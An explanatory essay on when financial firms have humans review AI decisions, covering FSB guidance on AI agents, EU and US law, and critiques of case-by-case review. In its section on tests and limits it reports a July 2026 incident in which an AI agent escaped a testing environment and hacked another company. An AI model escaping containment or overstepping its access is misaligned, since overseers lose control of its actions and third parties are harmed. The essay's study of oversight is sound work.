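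In its June draft, the FSB suggested two other practices relevant to drift. Firms would track when people override AI recommendations and use the patterns to improve the system, and they would define triggers for changing the form of oversight when performance changes. A bank could double its reviews whenever overrides rise sharply. But it should be careful about retraining the model on those overrides, because the model will also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

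Attackers who learn the score are a different problem because they deliberately change their behaviour. A trigger that multiplies probability by amount makes review harder to avoid as the sum grows. With a cut-off of $20, a thief who wants to move $50,000 without review has to keep the estimated chance of error below 0.04%, while a $500 theft only has to stay below 4%. Splitting the $50,000 into ten equal payments raises the limit to 0.4% for each. The bank can respond by using the total sent to a payee over several days as L, much as Brazil's night-time cap on Pix applies to all of a night's transfers combined.

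Banks can also give more weight to information that thieves have trouble faking, such as whether the receiving account has just taken in money from many strangers. A patient attacker can still spend weeks making a payment look safe, and a risk-based trigger is weaker against that attacker than a check on every large sum. Supporters therefore have to argue that such attacks are rare enough, or small enough in total, for the savings elsewhere to outweigh the losses.

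### The FSB's change of wording

The FSB's June 2026 draft included both value-based and risk-based triggers. It proposed human approval for agents' transactions above a certain value, for high-risk actions, and for steps outside the agent's assigned scope, and it gave a low confidence score as an example of when a person should step in. It also suggested that firms keep an audit trail and restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

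The final guidance of 15 October recommends risk-based triggers and, according to CNA, describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB said it strengthened the recommendations because of feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in AI agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve.

*Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), in the Greek technology publication InfoCom, reports that the final version links the intensity of oversight to the importance and risk of each use and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft already listed those five factors, so the new part is the request that firms define the specific conditions in which an agent needs approval.

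It is unclear from either account whether the line about transactions above a certain value was kept. Even if it was not, a firm could still include an amount among its risk-based conditions. The change therefore shifts the emphasis from value to risk, but it is not evidence that the FSB considered and rejected dollar thresholds.

The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the FSB now says agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That weakens the argument for dollar thresholds that compares agents to junior staff. A bank lets a junior loan officer approve small loans alone partly because it can roughly predict the mistakes a junior officer makes. An agent that misreads its instructions might make a mistake on a $300 payment as easily as on a $30,000 one.

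### Who should set the trigger

Financial firms had pressed for flexibility during the consultation. GFMA supported the FSB's decision not to define "materiality", meaning how much an AI application matters to a firm. It argued that specific thresholds might make the guidance less flexible, and that firms are best placed to judge materiality from an application's nature, scale, purpose and autonomy, and its possible effect on customers or markets. GFMA was discussing whole applications, not limits on single payments, but by the same reasoning, each firm would decide its own dollar limits.

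GFMA also argued that rigid requirements for a particular technology soon become obsolete, and that supervisors should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. For low-risk uses, it suggested that automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may do better than manual checks that add nothing.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, made a more detailed proposal in its *Response to Consultation* (July 2026). It recommended "escalation boundaries" that determine when an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. Firms would set these boundaries according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. They would forbid some actions, require one or two people to approve others, and place additional controls on others still.

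A dollar threshold doesn't account for whether a payment can be reversed. Take two $5,000 payments, each with a 1% chance of error. If the bank can recover 80% of the first, L is $1,000 and review is worth $6. If it can recover none of the second, review is worth $30. At $12 a review, the bank should check only the second, but no threshold based on the amount can separate them.

JPMorgan Chase considers human review an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. But it says review has practical limits when AI agents work with other agents, so firms also need preventive controls and automated escalation. It opposes applying the same controls to every agent because agents differ in what they can do and which systems they can access.

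The bank and GFMA's members know their own systems better than any regulator does. They would also bear the cost of stricter rules, and this matters because a firm that sets its own trigger decides whose losses to count. Suppose a bank has to refund only 40% of what a customer loses on the $900 payment to a new payee. If the bank counts only its own loss, L is $360 and review is worth $10.80. Review costs $12, so the bank skips it, even though it is worth $27 when the customer's loss is included.

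A firm could also reduce its review staff and then raise the cut-off until the queue fits the reviewers who remain. Each step might look reasonable in the firm's risk assessment, and nobody outside the firm would notice unless losses rose.

Supporters of risk-based triggers can answer that the regulator can prevent this without setting the trigger itself. It could require firms to include customers' losses in L, write down their figures for p, q and c, and explain any change to the cut-off. Some payment rules go further and tie the sums a firm may exempt from checks to its measured fraud rate. Fixed dollar thresholds are open to the same abuse when firms choose them. A bank short of staff can raise a threshold from $10,000 to $20,000, though an outsider can at least see the change.

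### Carrying out and recording the decision

A trigger for AI agents has to work after an agent decides to act and before it does. According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, Singapore's SAFR framework is based on the premise that agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. The check before each action is therefore automatic, and only some actions are referred to a person.

Fintech News Singapore lists four components: agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log. Suppose an agent that manages a company's cash proposes to pay $18,000 to a new supplier. The system first identifies the agent and checks its authority. If the agent may pay only existing suppliers, the disposition engine rejects the payment. If it may also pay new ones, the engine applies the institution's controls and risk thresholds, and a rule about first payments to new payees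 might send the payment to a reviewer. The engine might approve a repeat payment to the same supplier automatically or let it proceed with a flag for monitoring. In each case the log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals later tampering.

An institution can install the checkpoint by building agents that produce a governance record before each action, or by adding a gateway that intercepts the requests its existing agents send to other systems. A gateway doesn't depend on the agent to report its next action, but it can check only the requests that pass through it.

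SAFR is not binding and lets the institution choose the trigger, which could be a $10,000 threshold or a risk score. Someone still has to decide how much risk calls for human review. Albu, writing in the trade publication The Paypers, gives the example of an agent that investigates possible money laundering, handles most cases alone and passes complex or ambiguous ones to an analyst. Too much human review cancels the savings from automation, and too little makes it unclear who is accountable, so firms need clear escalation thresholds and a structured review process.

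A log of this kind partly answers the complaint that risk-based triggers are hard to audit. If the firm also stores the score, the model version and the input data, an auditor can rerun the calculation and confirm that the firm followed its own rule. To check whether the scores were accurate, the auditor has to compare them with outcomes. Among 20,000 payments that each scored 0.1%, about 20 should go wrong. If 60 did, the model was understating the risk by a factor of three, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

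The test is weakest for large payments because there are few of them. If a bank makes 2,000 payments of $50,000 in a year and the model gives each a 0.01% chance of error, the auditor should expect 0.2 errors. If the true rate were five times as high, every one of those payments would be worth reviewing at $12 each, but there would still be a 37% chance of a year with no errors. In such a year, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model's scores were accurate.

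## The case for review by type of decision, whatever the amount

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Neither a dollar threshold nor a risk-based trigger would be likely to send such a refusal to a reviewer. If the contract ran for two years, €240 was at stake. If one such refusal in 20 is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, a review is worth €7.20 (0.6 × 0.05 × €240) and might cost €12. The dispute still reached the EU's highest court, because EU law on automated decisions applies based on how a decision affects a person and sets no minimum sum.

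Supporters of review by type of decision want a person involved whenever a firm refuses someone credit, recommends a product that could tie up their savings, freezes their account or takes a step it cannot undo. They accept that this will sometimes cost more than it saves.

### Reasons that don't depend on the sum

Part of the argument is about dignity. A credit score predicts that an applicant will behave as people with similar characteristics did. If 15% of that group defaulted, a lender may refuse everyone in it, including the 85% who would have repaid. Supporters believe that a lender owes each applicant a decision by someone who has considered her own circumstances, even if the model is more accurate on average than a loan officer. But loan officers also judge people by group, sometimes on worse grounds, and an applicant may well prefer an accurate model to a prejudiced official. The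 argument from dignity therefore supports review only if the reviewer considers the applicant's own circumstances.

A right to be heard is also useful in practice, because the applicant often knows things that the file leaves out. An unpaid debt in the file may belong to someone with the same name, or her income may have dropped for six months while she was on parental leave. A reviewer who talks to the applicant gets new evidence instead of rereading the same misleading facts the model used. Because a refused loan leaves no repayment record, the applicant's objection may also be the lender's only sign that the model was wrong.

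Supporters could add these reasons to the earlier formula as a value, v, for the hearing itself:

v + q × p × L > c

The value v doesn't depend on the chance of error, because even an applicant whom the lender was right to refuse has a claim to be heard. In the phone example, v only has to exceed €4.80 for review to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure v, but legislators in effect set it high for the decisions they list and at zero for all others.

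### Article 22 and the credit score

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

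A firm may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender therefore has two main options. It can have a person genuinely make the decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or automate the decision under one of these exceptions and offer human intervention afterwards to anyone who asks.

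In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

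That argument would have left a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender, which might have had to, did not know.

The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications when the score was too low. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds a company even if nobody complains. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions. The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, and its holding doesn't cover a score that the lender treats as a minor factor among several, though the court did not say how minor the factor has to be.

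The Austrian phone customer's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what a person needs to know to contest a decision. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information the credit agency gave her showed that her credit standing was very good. But the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month. It had explained only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight.

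The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, in a form she could understand and use to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an agency might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed if the agency's records had not included a certain unpaid bill. If an agency claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

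Both cases support the claim that small refusals can hide serious errors or leave people unable to find out what happened. They also show that enforcing a legal right can be too slow to help someone who needs a phone or a loan this month. The SCHUFA complainant went to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. In the Austrian case, a national court found against the agency in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU's judgment.

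### The new right for borrowers

Many borrowers now have a quicker remedy under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Article 18 lets a consumer demand human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess her creditworthiness. She can ask for a clear explanation, put her own case, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her about her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

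The word "involves" makes this right broader than Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If software assesses an applicant and a loan officer then makes a genuine decision, the directive applies but Article 22 may not.

The previous directive generally covered loans of €200 to €75,000, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). The new directive has no minimum, and its maximum of €100,000 doesn't apply to unsecured loans for home renovation. It excludes mortgages. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explained that short-term, high-cost loans of under €200 can harm consumers. They justified the right to human intervention by the "high stakes" of credit scores, which can determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications.

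The directive's €100,000 limit excludes large loans, whereas a dollar threshold for review would exclude small ones. Someone who buys a €60 pair of shoes through a "buy now, pay later" company can have the right to human intervention, but someone who borrows €150,000 for a boat does not have it under this directive. National governments may relax some rules on advertising and information for loans under €200, but they can't drop Article 18 on the grounds that a loan is small. They may drop it for certain member-owned lenders and for some repayment arrangements with borrowers who are in default or likely to default, though these borrowers may have a particular need to explain their circumstances to a person.

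The directive also does not cover small businesses, because it defines a consumer as someone acting for purposes outside their trade or profession. The owner who applied for the $80,000 business loan in the earlier example could not rely on it.

The right doesn't guarantee a loan. A lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a reviewer cannot approve an application out of sympathy. Under the directive, a lender that later finds a mistake in its own assessment also cannot cancel the loan or worsen its terms, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This gives lenders a reason to check approvals before they sign, though the directive lets them choose how.

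In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomed the EU consumer credit directive's protection against excessive debt but warned of high bureaucratic costs. Its members have a commercial interest in easy credit, and its complaint covers the whole directive, not just the rules on human intervention.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores in its list of high-risk uses, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the date as 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, the stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that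 check compliance were not ready.

*Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires a bank that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

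None of this obliges the bank to review each refusal. Article 14 requires confirmation by at least two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. The legislators wrote no similar rule for credit scores. A bank might therefore comply by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

However, a bank can't escape the high-risk category just by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The draft excludes from the category systems that assess only companies, even if the lender looks at the creditworthiness of an owner who is backing the loan.

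The effect of the duty on automation bias is also uncertain. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company's warning about the bias may do little to help a loan officer whose employer expects her to clear a case every two minutes.

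Customers whose accounts are frozen get less protection under the Act, because the credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Suppose a fraud model blocks a customer's account on the day her rent is due. She may still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if the decision was solely automated and affected her significantly. But the GDPR allows national or EU law to authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud, if that law includes safeguards. According to the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, those safeguards must include the right to human intervention.

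### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has moved further towards relying on appeals after the decision. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Firms can now automate most decisions with significant effects without first meeting one of the three EU exceptions, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender can therefore refuse applicants automatically as long as it provides human intervention for those who object.

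Under the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, people can generally opt out of automated processing for significant decisions, including decisions about loans, so that a person is involved before the decision is made. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology must follow the rules from January 2027. Many loan applications fall outside both options, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal financial privacy law already covers.

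As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required lenders to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible, when an AI system played a substantial part in refusing someone a loan. It also required them to give reasons and let the person correct wrong data. In 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 2026 to allow more time for changes.

### Investment advice

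An unsuitable investment is harder to correct through an appeal, because the client may not discover the problem for years. A rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, therefore requires a person to approve the sale beforehand.

FINRA's Rule 2330 covers recommendations to buy or exchange deferred variable annuities. These are insurance contracts that invest the buyer's money in funds and can pay an income later, often in retirement. They can carry high fees, and a buyer who withdraws early may pay a surrender charge. A registered principal, a supervisor with a specific qualification, must review the application within a set time and before the firm sends it to the insurer. The principal may approve it only with a reasonable basis to believe that the purchase suits the customer.

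The rule has no minimum amount, so a $5,000 annuity needs a principal's approval just as a $500,000 one does. A $10,000 threshold would exempt the smaller sale, even if the $5,000 were all of the customer's savings. FINRA singled out a product with known problems and left most other recommendations under more general supervision. This trigger is easy to apply because everyone can tell whether a product is a deferred variable annuity. However, it does nothing for a customer whose adviser recommends an equally expensive product of another kind.

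The rules differ in when they bring in a person.

| Rule | Decisions covered | When a person is involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | On request, usually after a refusal |
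| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Credit scoring of individuals | Staff must be able to step in, but need not review every case |
| UK data law | Significant, solely automated decisions | Afterwards, on request |
| California's rules | Significant automated decisions, with many financial data exempt | Before, through an opt-out, or afterwards, through an appeal |
| Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | Adverse decisions in areas such as lending | Afterwards, on appeal, if technically feasible |
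| FINRA Rule 2330 | Recommended purchases and exchanges of deferred variable annuities | Before every sale |

Only the FINRA rule requires a person to review every case before the decision takes effect. The lending rules mostly give the applicant a way to challenge a refusal.

### When a human step counts

A firm could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines, revised in 2018 and cited by the CJEU in the Dun & Bradstreet case, that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

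In 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated. Although the case concerned work, a bank that freezes a customer's account for suspected fraud could face the same question about its employees' involvement.

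In SCHUFA, a related case, the credit agency pointed to the lender's later decision, but the CJEU did not treat that decision as decisive because the score almost always determined the outcome. The court did not rule on any particular employee's review, but a bank whose staff follow a score in nearly every case should expect a court to ask what their review adds.

British and Californian law now include similar tests. British law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". California's regulator requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision.

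How often a reviewer agrees with the model is, on its own, weak evidence of how well she reviews. Suppose 98% of a lender's automated refusals are correct. In 500 cases, a perfect reviewer would overturn ten, and an employee who upheld every refusal would overturn none. A regulator that saw only that the lender upheld 98% or 100% of refusals might not be able to tell good work from bad. It would learn more by checking whether the reviewer opened the bank statements, how long she spent on each case, and whether her manager penalised her for overrides. A reviewer can pass all these checks and still miss unfair refusals, so meeting the legal test doesn't show what share of them she catches.

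### Mandatory review or a right to ask

The main practical objection to decision-type triggers is that they send many small cases to review. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a month and refuses 15,000 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing every refusal would take 2,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about 18 people. If the lender reviewed refusals only when applicants asked for a person, and 3% did, the reviews would take 75 hours.

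Mandatory review could also change who gets credit. A pay-later company that earns €2 on each purchase it approves and refuses one application in ten would earn €180 per 100 applications. If it had to spend €12 on reviewing each refusal, the reviews would cost €120. The company could save money by approving doubtful customers, which might produce the kind of debts the Consumer Credit Directive is meant to prevent. It might also stop offering small loans.

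A right to human review on request costs much less per corrected error than mandatory review, because applicants who know the lender has made a mistake are more likely to request it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused applicants request human review, as do 5% of the others, which makes about 73 requests. Roughly a third of these involve an error, compared with one in 20 of all refusals. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see and each review costs $30, review on request corrects 15 errors for about $2,200, while mandatory review would correct 30 for $30,000.

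The 15 people who miss out may not be random. If half of the 50 wrongly refused applicants are confident with paperwork and 80% of them ask for a review, while only 20% of the other half do, reviewers will correct 12 errors in the first group and three in the second. People who don't read the lender's language well, work long hours or expect officials to ignore them may be the least likely to ask. An appeal system can therefore make lending less fair between groups even as it reduces the total number of errors. Clear notices and an easy form should narrow the gap, as the duty to tell rejected applicants about their rights is meant to do.

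These figures support a right to human review on request for most small credit refusals. The applicant knows about the refusal at once, and the lender can usually still make the loan. The case for mandatory review is stronger when the person harmed won't notice in time, as with unsuitable advice, or when nobody can reverse the result, as with a payment the bank cannot recover. Account freezes fall between these cases. The bank can't discuss a freeze beforehand without warning a possible thief, but an innocent customer may miss her rent within a day, so a right to request review helps her little unless the bank responds within hours.

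## The case against reviewing decisions one by one

People who favour review by amount, by risk or by type of decision disagree about which cases to review, but they all expect the reviewer to improve the decision. A fourth group doubts that reviewers do, and thinks having them can even make the AI's own errors more common, because a firm that trusts its reviewers may release a weaker system.

Suppose a lender would normally reject any model that is wrong in more than 1% of cases, but accepts one that is wrong in 3% because its loan officers will check every recommendation. If the loan officers catch 60% of the errors, 1.2% of the final decisions are still wrong. The lender has paid for the reviews and still has more errors than it would have had using a model with a 1% error rate and no review.

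### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this case in detail. It covers 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk scores used by US courts and a child-protection agency. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official must have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

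Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages token approvals, and officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the US, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Policies on meaningful involvement typically call for reviewers to understand the system and not rely on it too much. But in some of the research that Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

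The underlying difficulty is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. But Green mentions that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many faulty scores.

The second part of the argument is that when the law requires review that doesn't work, officials and the public come to believe that a faulty system is safe to use. Green's example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use.

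Mandatory review also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to the people who review its output. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use. A bank would make the same mistake if it disciplined a fraud analyst for releasing one bad payment out of the 300 she had to clear that day, without asking who chose the model or set her quota.

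Green still wants agencies to supervise algorithms, but proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the use in writing and provide experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm effectively. The experiments would ideally test members of the public first and then the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a reliable algorithm do most of the work, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

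Green wrote about governments but noted that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. A bank could run the experiment by planting 200 known errors among the recommendations its reviewers see. If the reviewers catch 120, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. The approval stage is harder to copy. A banking supervisor could examine the evidence, but no elected body like a city council would vote on it, and the public would probably never see it.

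### Scale and running costs

In its June draft, the FSB called it impractical for people to monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. A person who approves the final payment may never see the step that went wrong.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the large bank whose analysts approve each new fraud rule monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Spending ten seconds on each signal would take almost 28,000 people working eight-hour days, which explains why the analysts work on the rules rather than on individual signals. The bank's AI agent has helped to write or update three quarters of its card-fraud rules.

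According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, consumer lenders have for decades decided on applications for products such as $5,000 personal loans with little human involvement, because staff time on each one would wipe out the profit. The newsletter also complains that lenders removed people wherever they could without asking whether each removal was wise. This history is therefore good evidence that reviewing every small loan is unaffordable, but not that customers are better off without review.

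The most quoted cost figure for AI agents comes from *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey. It estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about an eighth at most.

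The figure leaves out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and it isn't about lending or payment decisions. McKinsey based it on its own analysis and published no dataset. A large share of a small total cost may also be worth paying. In another McKinsey example, opening a bank account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people to oversee them, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey still expects experts to review 10% to 20% of agents' runs in customer onboarding.

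*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites the McKinsey figure to argue that a bank should be able to name the risk each human checkpoint controls. It would keep human judgment for cases such as rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties. It therefore supports fewer, better-chosen reviews, a position closer to the case for risk-based triggers than to Green's argument.

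### Testing, monitoring and limits

A bank that oversees the system starts before release by running the model on data it was not trained on, comparing the results with those of a different kind of model, and assigning staff to try to make it fail. Delaying a faulty model at this stage can prevent more errors than a year of individual reviews. In one of the FSB's case studies, a bank found substantive adverse outcomes when it assessed a machine-learning model, so it postponed further deployment and kept its existing model.

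By monitoring outcomes after release, staff can find errors that are visible only in the totals. Suppose a model slightly understates the income of seasonal workers, so the lender refuses 24% of them when it should refuse 20%. Each refusal looks reasonable to a loan officer who sees one file at a time. But in 5,000 applications from seasonal workers, the lender would expect 1,000 refusals and find 1,200, which is far too many to be chance. Once it corrects the model, every later applicant benefits, including those who would never have asked for a review. To detect the error this way, the lender needs a sound estimate of the right refusal rate, which it may not have.

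The FSB's draft treats closer human oversight as one possible response when monitoring reveals a problem, often as a temporary measure until the firm fixes the cause. It also recommends giving the monitoring to people who did not design the system and so have less reason to defend it.

Shutdown limits deal with faults that develop faster than people can react. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments an hour of $900 each, and a fault sends all of them to accounts it has never paid before. If nobody notices for three hours, the company loses $270,000, and a $10,000 review threshold would catch none of the payments. A daily cap of $50,000 on payments to new payees would stop the agent after 55 payments. The cap would also make the 56th new supplier wait on a busy day without any fault. The FSB's draft therefore allows for gradual versions of these limits, in which the system hands work back to people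 in stages.

### Sampling by the dollar

Firms can also check a random sample of decisions. A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of selection, which wastes effort if a few cases account for much of the money. Auditors address this with monetary-unit sampling, which selects cases in proportion to their dollar value.

The auditor lists the payments, keeps a running total of their amounts and chooses a sampling interval, say $100,000. She picks a random starting dollar within the first $100,000 and every 100,000th dollar after it. Any payment that contains one of those dollars goes into the sample. A $5,000 payment therefore has a 5% chance of selection, and she always picks a payment of $100,000 or more.

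Here is how that works for a month in which a company pays out $10 million.

| Size of payment | Number | Chance of selection | Expected number in sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| $5,000 | 1,400 | 5% | 70 |

The auditor checks about 95 payments. A $10,000 threshold would require slightly more reviews (105) and leave all 1,400 small payments unexamined. A simple random sample of 95 would miss all five of the largest payments about 70% of the time.

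The sample also gives an estimate of the total error. If the auditor finds a $5,000 payment that went to the wrong account, it represents about $100,000 of such payments, because she had only a one in 20 chance of picking it. If only $1,000 of the payment was wrong, it represents $20,000 of error. If she finds no errors at all, she can be 95% confident that the month's errors come to less than about $300,000, or 3% of the money. That may be good enough for a set of accounts, but a customer could still lose $5,000 without the sample catching it.

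Splitting a payment doesn't help a thief much against this method. A single $50,000 payment has a 50% chance of being selected. If the thief divides it into ten payments of $5,000, the chance that the auditor picks at least one is still about 40%.

Auditors normally sample after the event, but a bank could draw the sample as payments arrive, by holding whichever payment takes the running total past the next $100,000 mark. The bank would then be reviewing individual cases again, with $100,000 as a fixed dollar threshold and smaller payments selected by chance.

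The method can't select refused loan applications, because it samples dollars paid out and they have none. A lender that wants to find wrongful refusals has to sample refusals separately, perhaps by the amount each applicant asked for.

### AI systems as checkers

Another option is to have a second AI system check the first. The FSB's draft suggests that firms may need this as they use AI in more places. Some securities regulators are experimenting with what their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker.

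Automated checks are attractive because they cost less than human review. Suppose a human review costs $12 and catches 60% of errors, while an automated check costs 5 cents and catches 45%. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, human review pays for itself only on payments above $200,000, while the automated check pays for itself above about $1,100.

However, the checker may share the first system's misunderstandings. Suppose 2,000 recommendations are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors, whatever their cause, misses 200. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker misses all 1,000 of those and 100 of the others, so it catches only 45%. A test that used only errors with other causes would still show a 90% catch rate.

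Two systems are more likely to fail together if they share an underlying model or training data. The FSB advises that comparisons between models are most useful when the second uses different data or methods. Even these differences don't help if both models read the same forged invoice. An employee who only rereads the invoice may also miss the forgery, but could discover it by phoning the supplier.

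### Where oversight of the system falls short

System oversight mostly protects later customers. If 14 of the 1,400 small payments in the earlier example go to a fraudster, the monthly sample has only about an even chance of including any of them, and the money may be gone by the time the sample is checked. The FSB itself warned that an AI agent's actions can be difficult or impossible to undo. A reviewer who holds a payment before it is sent can prevent a loss that monitoring would only detect afterward, so the argument against case review is weakest for large payments that the bank cannot recover.

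The FSB's final guidance kept approvals for higher-risk cases, despite its remark about real-time monitoring. One can believe that nobody can watch every step an agent takes and still want a person to approve its $200,000 payments.

Tests and limits can fail too. CNA reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that passes its tests may also behave differently once it has new tools or prompts. The people who read the test results and monitoring reports can be as complacent as any reviewer, so Green's demand for evidence should apply to them as well. A bank could plant a fault in a copy of the system and time how long its monitoring staff take to find it.

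The remaining disagreement is about accountability. Supporters of case review say that when a named loan officer signs a refusal, the applicant has someone who must explain it. With system oversight, an executive may answer for a million decisions without being able to explain any of them. Green would reply that the loan officer's signature protects the executive. The Business Times article accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. But it is fair to hold the loan officer accountable for her signature only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse to sign. The executive who decided how many files she had to clear in a day should answer for that decision.

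## Does the size of a transaction show where the harm is?

Even people who doubt case-by-case review often accept it for a $200,000 payment that the bank cannot recover. Supporters of fixed dollar thresholds extend that reasoning to every payment above some lower sum. They are right if payments above the threshold cause most of the harm and people can't easily avoid review by making smaller payments. Because of inflation, a sum that was large when a bank chose it may be ordinary 20 years later.

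### Where the money goes

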